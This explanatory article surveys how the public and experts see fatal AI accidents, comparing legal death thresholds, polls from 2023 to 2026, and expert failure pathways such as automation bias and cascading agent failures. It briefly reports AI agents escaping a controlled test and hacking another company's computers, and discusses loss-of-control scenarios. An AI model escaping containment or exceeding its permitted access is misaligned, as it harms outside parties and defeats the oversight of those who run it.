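# Public fears of deadly AI accidents: how the public and experts see the danger, what has happened so far, and what safety people demand

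## What counts as an AI accident, and how many deaths make a catastrophe?

An AI accident is harm that an artificial intelligence system causes without anyone involved intending it. The system may malfunction or be badly designed, its users may rely on it too much, or its operators may lose control of it, so that it acts against their wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Computers have long helped make life-and-death decisions in aircraft, radiotherapy machines, weapons, power grids and cars. General-purpose AI, which includes the models behind chatbots and software agents, is newer. These models can do many kinds of task, and people use them in ways their developers never planned.

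Pollsters ask the public whether AI could cause a catastrophe, researchers ask experts how probable one is, and legislators in Europe and the United States have written thresholds for serious harm into law. These groups can easily misunderstand one another, because "accident" and "catastrophe" each have several meanings. For a Californian legislator, 51 deaths can be enough to count as a catastrophe, while some forecasters reserve the word for the death of a tenth of humanity. Many survey respondents have never had to name a figure.

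### Accident, misuse and structure

Most discussions divide harm from AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe this division and argue that it is incomplete. In their account, misuse is unethical use by a person, most clearly with malice, and an accident happens when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. Both ideas direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, and so to remedies such as deterring the culprit or making the engineer more careful.

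The category they added, structural risk, covers pressures that contribute to harm indirectly, such as competition between companies or armies, career incentives, and a market that rewards speed. A risk is structural to the extent that it would stay much the same if any one person behaved better. AI can also create such pressures. If it helped states track submarines that carry nuclear missiles, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so escalate early in a crisis. People could then die even though every AI system had worked as designed and nobody had misused one.

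Their best example is the Uber test car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed a brittle vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Better vision software would not have addressed their reasons for doing so. The engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

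A single event can fit all three descriptions, as in this invented case. A hospital installs software that uses patients' records to rank arrivals in the emergency department by urgency. After a routine update, the software stops receiving blood test results. It treats each missing result as normal, shows no warning, and moves several patients with blood poisoning down the queue. Four of them die before a nurse notices the pattern.

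An engineer would call this an accident, because the program handled missing data wrongly, and would say it needs an alarm. The supplier's lawyer might prefer "misuse", because the instructions required a nurse to confirm every ranking and a manager had dropped that step to save time. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act has a term for the manager's conduct, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use outside a system's intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. Somebody studying the hospital's finances might point to a funding formula that penalised long waiting times and to suppliers who won contracts by shipping updates quickly. Those pressures would likely cause the same trouble at the next hospital even if the manager and the programmer were dismissed.

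All of this can be true at once, but counting accidents requires a dividing line, and the most workable one is intent. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. The manager ignored the instructions but did not want anybody to die, so the four deaths count as accidental, whatever pressures contributed to them. If he had cut the laboratory connection to hurt patients, they would count as misuse.

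That line puts negligence on the accident side, which not everyone accepts. Under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, commenters discussed the view that negligent but unintended events fall between the two categories and may account for most of the risk of an existential catastrophe. The worry is that "accident" sounds like bad luck. Rohin Shah replied that the word doesn't excuse anyone when a product is already in use, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the more forgiving label, though he agreed that in other cases "accident" does suggest that nobody is to blame. His reply seems right for the triage software, where calling the event an accident means that the manager didn't intend it, but he might still deserve to lose his job.

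### From one death to extinction

The lowest threshold in use is a single death. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have to report these incidents, but the Act does not call them catastrophes. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, notes that the Commission's draft guidance on the term covers only "high-risk" systems, and that a separate duty applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

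American legislators set the bar higher and aimed it at a narrower target. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, concerns frontier models, general-purpose models whose developers used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train them. The archive copy of the law, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Size alone is not enough. The model must also do one of the following:

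- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

On a plain reading, the law's definition excludes ordinary malfunctions, however many people they kill. Suppose a frontier model ran the triage software in a hundred hospitals and the same undetected fault killed 200 people. Those deaths would seem to fall outside the definition because nobody built a weapon, the model did not evade anyone's control, and manslaughter is not on the list of crimes. A court might stretch the wording, and the law's preamble does mention "malfunctions" beside "malicious uses" as a source of catastrophic risk. Loss of control is the only kind of accident that the definition clearly covers. The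 law also sets a lower bar for it, since a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same figures and the same three routes, according to the New York State Senate's text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025. She signed the amendment with the current wording on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The earlier version used the term "critical harm" and, as the *Guide to the RAISE Act* summarises it, required 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 used a similar figure of more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Because both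 states halved the number while redrafting, it looks more like a convention than the result of a calculation.

Researchers who ask for probabilities have mostly set their thresholds far higher. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the possible harm from 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-level scale. In the full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, the third level, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties. The fourth, "severe", runs up to one million deaths, and "catastrophic" covers anything above that. An incident with 60 deaths could therefore meet the Californian definition of a catastrophe but rate only as "substantial" on the experts' scale.

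Forecasters have used both low and high death thresholds. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a "harm event" with at least 50 deaths, and separately about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity's survival also used the 10% figure. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, that tournament defined "extinction" as a world population below 5,000, which included outcomes with a few thousand survivors.

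| Threshold | Deaths needed | Other ways to qualify | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | 1, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | European Commission |
| California SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, by one of three routes | More than $1 billion of property damage, by the same routes | AGORA |
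| New York RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, by the same three routes | More than $1 billion of property damage, not counting falls in share values | New York State Senate |
| Forecasting panel, "harm event" | At least 50 | $100 billion of damage | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 2026 Delphi study, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion of loss; harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse | Saeri and colleagues |
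| Forecasting tournament and panel, global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity within five years, roughly 800 million people today | None | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Forecasting tournament, extinction | All but 5,000 people | None | Astral Codex Ten |

It is unclear whether any event on record would qualify for the 10% row within the five-year limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades.

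Only the last two rows measure deaths alone. In all the others, financial or other damage can count instead, and the amount of money treated as equal to a death varies widely. Dividing each money threshold by the matching casualty threshold gives $20 million of property damage per person killed or seriously injured in the state laws, $2 billion per death for the forecasting panel's harm event, and $100,000 per death on the Delphi scale. The panel's threshold is therefore easiest to reach through deaths, since the loss of one full airliner would be enough. The Delphi scale's is easier to reach through money, and the experts were told to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. Someone who pictured a financial crash with no deaths could properly call it catastrophic, so a probability of "catastrophic harm" from that study is not a probability of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues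 acknowledge that their experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm and that the steps for different kinds may not be equivalent.

The research thresholds also don't separate accidents from misuse. The forecasting panel's members named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the most likely sources of a harm event, and either would count. In the Delphi study, the most far-reaching risk, "dangerous capabilities", includes harm from malicious people, systems with the wrong goals and simple failures.

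### Worry, perceived likelihood and forecasts

Polls are even harder to place on this scale. When a pollster asks about a "catastrophic event" without defining the term, one respondent may think of a plane crash and another of the end of the world, and the resulting percentage combines their answers. That percentage cannot go in any row of the table, and no statistical correction can fix this afterwards.

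GovAI's *Appendix B* gives the exact wording of one such survey, of 2,000 American adults, which is old enough that it described OpenAI as a non-profit. Respondents rated how likely various global risks were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The highest impact rating was "catastrophic", which was not tied to a number of deaths. It was chosen by 14.6% of those who rated the harmful consequences of AI, and by almost the same share of those who rated a global recession, which the questionnaire described only as economic decline, falling incomes and unemployment. Many people, then, will call something catastrophic even if it involves no deaths. The AI item also covered "intended or unintended consequences", so it mixed accidents with misuse. The survey defined a global risk as one with a "significant negative impact" on at least 10% of the world's population, whereas the forecasting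 tournament's 10% referred to deaths.

Polls, expert elicitations and forecasting panels differ in what they measure as well as in their wording. A representative poll measures how common an attitude is in a population at the time. An expert elicitation measures what people with relevant knowledge believe when a procedure requires them to commit to an answer. In a Delphi study such as Saeri and colleagues', the experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their ratings over several rounds. The researchers write that the averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecasting panel measures the probability its members give to a defined event happening by a deadline, so that people can later check who was right.

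A person's worry about an event, sense of how likely it is and numerical forecast can therefore differ. Someone may worry a good deal about a plane crash while thinking it very improbable. If asked how likely a crash is, she will give a rough judgement, and the answer options may make it rougher. The lowest band in the GovAI survey was "less than 5%", which the researchers coded as 2.5%. A respondent who thought the chance of serious harm from AI was one in ten thousand had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was one in twenty-five. The difference between those two estimates matters a great deal for an event that might kill millions.

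Forecasters can express such small numbers, but those numbers may be wrong. Many panels include superforecasters, whom organisers select for their exceptionally accurate record in past tournaments. Nobody has a record of accuracy on forecasts for the year 2100, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that the records of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament cover short time horizons.

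## How many people fear that AI will cause mass deaths?

In July 2023, more than four in five American voters thought that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, according to one of the few poll questions that mention accidents. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation, commissioned the poll from the polling company YouGov, which questioned 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July.

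The exact share is uncertain. AIPI's press release announcing the result, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, gives 83% in its opening sentence and 86% in its list of findings, both for the July poll, and does not explain the difference. The 86% cannot have come from AIPI's second wave of 1,118 voters, polled from 2 to 6 September, because the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported it for the July poll. The three-point difference hardly matters when the majority is this large.

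A bigger problem is that neither the release nor the newspaper gives the wording of the question. The Washington Examiner adds that 7% thought such an event unlikely. That suggests voters chose from a scale of likelihood, and that "could" lumps together everyone who picked anything above the bottom of it. (The newspaper also has 82% of voters in favour of slowing AI down, where the release has 72%, so its figures need some care.)

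AIPI was open about its purpose, writing that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion". This doesn't make the result false, since YouGov did the fieldwork and later pollsters without such a mission also found widespread unease. But AIPI wanted politicians to see a worried electorate, and a sponsor normally chooses the questions and the headline.

Three months earlier, Elsey and Moss (2023) of the think tank Rethink Priorities had found the public much less worried in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They surveyed 2,444 American adults online and adjusted the answers to match the population. They estimated that only 4% of adults would name AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. AI ranked last among the five specific threats listed, which also included climate change, asteroids and pandemics. In daily life,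 72% worried about the negative effects of AI only a little or not at all.

### How one public gives all these answers

Elsey and Moss designed their survey partly to check another YouGov poll from early 2023, whose figures they quote. Together with AIPI's, these results range from 4% to 86%, and all the polling took place in one country within about four months.

| What American respondents thought or felt in 2023 | Deadline | Share | Source |
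|---|---|---|---|
| AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | None stated | 83% or 86% | AIPI |
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | "Eventually" | 76% | AIPI |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | None | 46% | YouGov, in Elsey and Moss |
| AI very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction | None | 44% | YouGov, in Elsey and Moss |
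| Worry at least a fair amount, in daily life, about the negative effects of AI | None | 28% | Elsey and Moss |
| AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction | 50 years | 22% | Elsey and Moss |
| AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction | 10 years | 9% | Elsey and Moss |
| AI is the single likeliest cause of human extinction | None | 4% | Elsey and Moss |

One person can hold nearly all of these opinions without contradicting herself. A voter might think there is a 5% chance that AI will some day accidentally cause a disaster, such as a blackout that kills thousands, and a 1% chance that it will wipe out humanity within fifty years. If a pollster asked whether AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, she would say yes, like 86% of people in AIPI's poll. She could also name nuclear war as the most likely way for humanity to end, and say that extinction by AI within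 ten years is not at all likely. In an ordinary week she might worry about her rent rather than AI, which would put her among the 72% who hardly worry.

The shares at the top of the table are high largely because the questions ask whether AI "could" cause a disaster, and anyone who gives that a small chance can honestly agree. This wording also makes people surprisingly insensitive to the size of the event. AIPI found that 83% or 86% agreed when asked about a "catastrophic event", and 76% still agreed when asked about a threat to the existence of the human race, although the second event could be millions of times deadlier. Calling an event likely is a stronger claim than calling it possible, and in the YouGov poll fewer than half of respondents thought extinction by AI even somewhat likely.

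The figure also falls when the question sets a deadline. YouGov set none, so its respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future, as Elsey and Moss point out. When Elsey and Moss asked the question with two time limits, 22% of respondents thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within ten. Both figures come from the same survey and answer options, so it is fair to attribute the difference to the deadline. The drop from YouGov's 44% to 22% is harder to interpret, because "somewhat likely" and "moderately likely" may not mean the same thing to everyone.

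Elsey and Moss argue that "concerned", the word in the YouGov poll, can express at least three things: how probable a respondent thinks the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious it makes her. Most people would presumably call the end of the human race concerning in the second sense. Elsey and Moss instead asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Because their question covered all such effects, including those on jobs, the 28% who worried at least a fair amount is best read as a rough ceiling on the share of Americans who were actively worrying about deaths from AI in April 2023.

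The question in the last row of the table allowed only one answer. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to destroy humanity, but nuclear war slightly more likely, would therefore not be counted in AI's 4%. Few people chose AI, but the figure doesn't measure how likely they thought an AI disaster was.

Agree-or-disagree questions, by contrast, raise the level of reported concern, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. In AIPI's July 2023 poll, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement itself grouped AI with those dangers. When Rethink Priorities made people choose between the same dangers, they chose nuclear war over AI by ten to one and pandemics over AI by two to one.

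How the pollster describes AI may matter as much as any of this. Elsey and Moss's largest disagreement with an earlier poll was over whether AI would do more good than harm. They estimated that 48% of adults expected more good, while Monmouth University, which had asked 805 people a similar question that January, found that 9% did. Monmouth had referred to "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots. It had also offered fewer answer options between good and harm. Elsey and Moss were not sure which of these differences, if either, explained the gap.

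Elsey and Moss also tested whether people were hiding their real views. Someone who fears looking unhinged might deny believing that AI will cause extinction, but should still be willing to guess that others believe it. The median guess was that 13% of Americans thought AI extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, and the average guess was 18%. Both were above the 9% who said so themselves. A few respondents may have hidden their views, or people may simply be bad at guessing what others think, and the survey could not distinguish between the two. Because the topic was probably new to most respondents, Elsey and Moss called for more work to ensure that such questions measure meaningful attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions".

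### Australia in 2024

The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) came closer to covering accidents in the engineering sense. Researchers at the University of Queensland and the group Ready Research ran it online in Australia from 18 January to 5 February 2024, with 1,141 adults and quotas for age, gender and state. They asked how concerned people were about 14 possible bad outcomes. Respondents were most concerned about AI acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy or out of line with human values. Their other greater worries included malfunctions in critical infrastructure, job losses, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. They were least concerned about AI-assisted surveillance and bias in automated decisions.

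This ranking surprised some readers, since bias and surveillance are already happening. The top item may have ranked first partly because it is so broad. People could have chosen it because they worried about a chatbot giving bad medical advice or about a system turning on its operators, since both are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Failure in critical infrastructure is more specific. Its high ranking suggests that Australians do worry about accidents in systems that lives depend on, but it doesn't show how many deaths they expect or how soon.

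Australians also seemed more worried about extinction than Americans had been in 2023. About one in three thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, compared with 22% in the Rethink Priorities survey. They ranked AI third among possible causes, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of pandemics and asteroids, which Americans had both ranked above AI. It is doubtful that this shows a difference between the countries, because nine months of heavy news coverage separated the surveys, and the Australian one asked about a long list of harms, which may have made people gloomier. The Australian survey was also funded by part of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity.

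### Late 2025: a wide range of worries

The 2023 polls surveyed people who had known ChatGPT for less than a year. Two large American surveys from the end of 2025 reached people with far more experience of the technology, and in both, mass death was a less prominent fear than the earlier headlines suggested.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, commissioned the bigger survey, called the Public Record. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025, for a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose the second point, "somewhat worried", or higher.

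By that generous standard, 64% worried about job losses, 56% about becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last at 27%, behind criminal use, surveillance and terrorism, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI and would presumably rather publish a low figure for civilisational collapse. But it also published plenty of unflattering results, including that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used.

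The Public Record's 27% measures something different from AIPI's 76% for a threat to human existence. It counts only respondents who felt personally concerned, which excludes people who accept the danger in principle but never think about it. Respondents also saw the rogue machine next to 19 other harms, many of them more familiar. No earlier technology has gone rogue, whereas Anthropic observes that the most common fears all have a precedent, such as the automation of factory work or social media.

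In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults from 7 to 16 October 2025. They asked whether using AI in science and technology would "have unintended consequences that are harmful", which is close to the definition of an accident. Some 69.5% agreed at least somewhat, though only 20% agreed strongly, and 11% disagreed. The question does not specify the harm, which could be anything from a rise in cheating at universities to a power failure that killed patients on ventilators.

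People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the figure a little, since 51.7% also agreed that AI would have valuable unintended outcomes. But that tendency can't explain the gap of nearly 18 points between the two questions, because they have the same form. The gap most likely reflects a real expectation that unintended outcomes will tend to be bad.

Another set of answers shows that few people have extinction in mind when they call AI risky. Eom and colleagues asked how risky AI would be for society, for the average American and for the respondent. One of the top two of five answers was chosen by 48.6% for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. Someone who expected AI to kill everybody soon would have to give the same answer to all three questions. People usually think they are safer than their neighbours, which may explain part of the difference.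 The rest suggests that many people who call AI risky for society are thinking of damage to institutions or to only some people.

The way AI was described may also have affected these answers. For these questions, the researchers described AI as a technology that can work without human supervision, and mentioned self-driving cars and military programmes. When they asked about generative AI, described as a tool for making images, text and music, the share who saw high risk to society dropped to 40.3%. Respondents may have been judging a different technology, or just reacting to the different wording.

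### September 2026: after the agent break-ins

By September 2026 the public could judge the danger of AI partly from real events. Over the summer OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's computers. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that a researcher at Anthropic then resigned publicly over fears that AI might wipe out humanity. Several pollsters began surveys within two weeks of one another.

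The polling firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% believed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described this as about two-thirds of respondents warning of "moderate risk". The three groups total 63%, but only 26% chose "moderate", which might mean a one in three chance to one person and one in a hundred to another.

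The 17% is more surprising, because it is hard to believe that one adult in six is almost certain that humanity will end. Some of them probably chose the top of the scale to express alarm. YouGov's poll in early 2023 also found that 17% thought extinction by AI "very likely". The questions were worded differently, so the matching figures don't prove that opinion stayed the same, but they don't suggest that the number of convinced pessimists has grown.

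Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. It found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. "Could potentially" is an even lower bar than AIPI's "could", and "concerned" has the ambiguity that Elsey and Moss criticized. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% also had a milder worry, that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The Straits Times used the word "disaster" in its headline about these results.

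Differences in wording and pollster must explain much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the 46% who told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about the end of the human race. YouGov has since repeated its question, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. For concern among the whole public to have risen by 27 points, it would have had to rise implausibly far among people who are neither liberal nor conservative.

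The break-ins did not visibly change people's general opinion of AI either. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed from March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%. This was the highest since the question was first asked in March, but a sample of this size can easily produce a three-point difference by chance. People were paying attention, as 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Opinion may have changed little because the people likely to be alarmed already were.

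### Who is more afraid

Fear of AI has started to differ by party. In 2023 the right was, if anything, slightly more fearful than the left. AIPI found that 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could threaten human existence, and Elsey and Moss estimated that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats would name it as the most likely cause of extinction. As late as October 2025, Eom and colleagues found almost no difference in how risky the parties thought AI was for society. But YouGov's trend shows liberals becoming more fearful than conservatives, and in the Politico poll 72% of respondents on the left saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 61% on the right (adding up the figures in The Blaze). The timing suggests that the split is due to politics as much as technology, because conservatives have read the same news about rogue agents while a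 Republican president has rejected calls for restraint.

Young adults are more worried than older ones. In the Wisconsin survey, 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 put the risk to society in the top two categories, against 44.1% of those over 65. Elsey and Moss also found that older people were less inclined to think extinction by AI at all likely. Eom and colleagues found that women see somewhat more risk than men (51.0% to 45.1%). In the Rethink Priorities survey, women were less likely than men to think that AI would ever outsmart people, but more of them wanted to pause its development, which suggests that people can fear AI without believing in superintelligence. Education made hardly any difference to perceived risk in the Wisconsin survey.

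People who use AI every day, both at work and at home, are less worried than the general public about every harm on Anthropic's list. They made up about 6% of Americans in late 2025 and tend to be young, male, urban and well educated. Anthropic thinks they are probably less worried because they are people who like new technology anyway. The survey can't show whether familiarity with AI reassures people.

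### Fear of accidents and fear of misuse

More Americans fear harm that people do with AI than harm that AI does by itself. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, 52% chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. The poll came only weeks after the public had learned that AI agents had broken into companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll report from September 2026, likewise found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to do so. Misuse also outranked AI acting on its own in the Public Record, as noted.

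Part of the explanation may be that many people don't think AI can act on its own. In the Wisconsin survey, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while a third disagreed. If AI only follows instructions, a disaster would require a person to cause it, either deliberately or by giving a foolish order.

Neither answer in this comparison quite matches the fear of accidents. "Autonomous agents doing harm" covers loss of control but leaves out accidents in which software fails while doing its job. Nobody used the invented hospital's triage software to do harm, and nobody would call it an autonomous agent turning on humanity. Quinnipiac gave respondents who worried about that sort of failure no suitable answer, though they could decline to choose, as 12% of respondents did. The 33% therefore can't represent everyone who fears accidents, and the 52% doesn't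 prove that most people consider accidents the lesser danger.

Only three of the questions are close to asking about that ordinary kind of failure. AIPI's was about accidental catastrophe, the Wisconsin researchers' about unintended harm, and SARA's about malfunctions in infrastructure. Most Americans accept that AI could do serious damage by mistake, and Australians rank breakdowns in vital systems among their greater concerns. However, none of the three questions mentions deaths, and no pollster here has asked people whether they expect AI accidents to kill large numbers. A majority may well expect it, but the surveys that come closest to measuring active worry, Rethink Priorities' in 2023 and the Public Record in 2025, both put it at little more than a quarter of adults.

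## How do experts think AI could kill many people by accident?

Experts who study AI accidents usually describe them as chains of events that start with a small fault and end in deaths. Most fall into one of four types: an AI system that runs something critical makes a mistake; people trust a system so much that they stop checking it; many connected systems fail together, too fast for anyone to step in; or a capable system pursues a goal that nobody intended, and its operators cannot stop it.

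The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which international experts review the evidence for policymakers, divides malfunctions into "reliability challenges" and "loss of control". Reliability challenges include failures in single systems and errors that AI agents pass to one another. The report covers over-trust in a separate chapter on human autonomy, presumably because over-trust comes from people's habits and can occur even when the software works as well as its makers claimed.

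### A wrong decision in a critical system

Developers train most modern AI systems on examples. The system learns patterns from those examples, but it may not behave sensibly when an input looks different. Engineers call this kind of error an out-of-distribution failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of software that mislabels pictures when the lighting or background changes. These failures often come without warning, because the software produces an answer for a strange input just as it does for a familiar one.

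Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that reads patients' monitors and sets the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The developers trained it on data from adults, but the hospital then extends it to the children's ward, where healthy patients have lower blood pressure. The system treats a child's normal reading as dangerously low and increases the dose, and the child's heart fails before a nurse reaches the bed. A fixed upper limit on the dose would have prevented this, and so would blocking the system from running for anyone under 16.

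This invented accident kills one child, but if 500 hospitals used the same software, many children could die before anyone connected the cases. Every copy of the program would make the same mistake on the same kind of patient, whereas tired doctors make different mistakes from one another.

An AI system can pass many ordinary tests and still have a catastrophic flaw. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately searched for situations that would make a trained system fail, and found failures that random testing would almost never have produced. General-purpose AI is even harder to test because nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask it to do. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The report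 concludes that these systems have become more reliable, but that no combination of methods yet makes them reliable enough for critical uses.

### People who stop checking

The second pathway begins when a person is asked to approve each decision, which is the obvious remedy. The danger grows as the system gets better, because the person finds fewer mistakes and checks less carefully. If the dosing system makes one mistake in 10,000 prescriptions, a nurse who checks 20 a shift will work 500 shifts on average before she finds one. By then she has good reason to think that checking is a waste of time. She glances at the screen and clicks "approve", her manager notices that she never finds mistakes and gives her more patients, and she misses the next wrong dose.

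Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Labelling data is not a life-or-death task. A nurse using AI might take more care, but she is also likely to have less time.

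More worryingly, a clinical study in the same review found that after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis, clinicians were about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. If that holds more widely, even doctors who check the AI's work may have become less able to spot its errors, and hospitals can't count on staff to take over when the system breaks down.

### Systems that fail together

The third pathway needs no serious mistake by any one system. In an example from *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025), AI agents trade power on behalf of companies, and their bids overload the software that controls the network, which can then destabilise the physical grid. Such a failure could kill people if, for instance, the agents all relied on the same faulty weather forecast on a freezing night. They would bid in the same direction within seconds,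 power lines would disconnect automatically to prevent damage, and a whole region would lose its heating. The engineers on duty would see the blackout but need hours to work out what caused it.

Errors spread when one agent makes an ordinary mistake and the next accepts it as valid input, and the consequences often grow at each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a cascading reliability failure. Agents also tend to lose track of the group's overall goal, so none of them may notice that the final result makes no sense. If several agents run on the same underlying model, they may all make the same error at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions this danger but adds that there is still little evidence of such failures in systems people actually use.

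### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a hazardous system will eventually have a catastrophic accident if it combines complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot follow at the time. Tight coupling means that each step triggers the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can pause the process or work around a fault. A nuclear reactor has both properties, while a dam is tightly coupled but fails in ways engineers understand, and a university has many unexpected interactions but they take months to do any damage.

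Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. Operators can usually see what broke when a single component fails, but in a normal accident several small faults combine into something they don't understand. Extra safety equipment can make this worse because it adds parts that can mislead people. Williams and Yampolskiy note that two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting readings, which further confused the operators.

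Reorganising the staff does not easily solve the problem either. According to Williams and Yampolskiy's account of the theory, central control makes a system simpler but couples its parts more tightly, while spreading out decision-making loosens the coupling but adds complexity. However, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow blamed some disasters on serious management failures and did not think the technology had made them inevitable.

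A group of researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts responded by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. They called them high-reliability organisations. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists five habits that these organisations share:

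- They are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses and treat a long run without accidents as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- They are reluctant to simplify, and employ people with different training who will interpret the same event differently.
- They are sensitive to operations. A small group always watches whether the system is behaving as its inputs would predict.
- They are committed to resilience, so teams practise improvising together when something surprises them.
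- They leave structures loose. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of a problem goes to everybody who might understand it.

These habits get around Perrow's dilemma because people make decisions locally but share the same goals and the same attention to safety.

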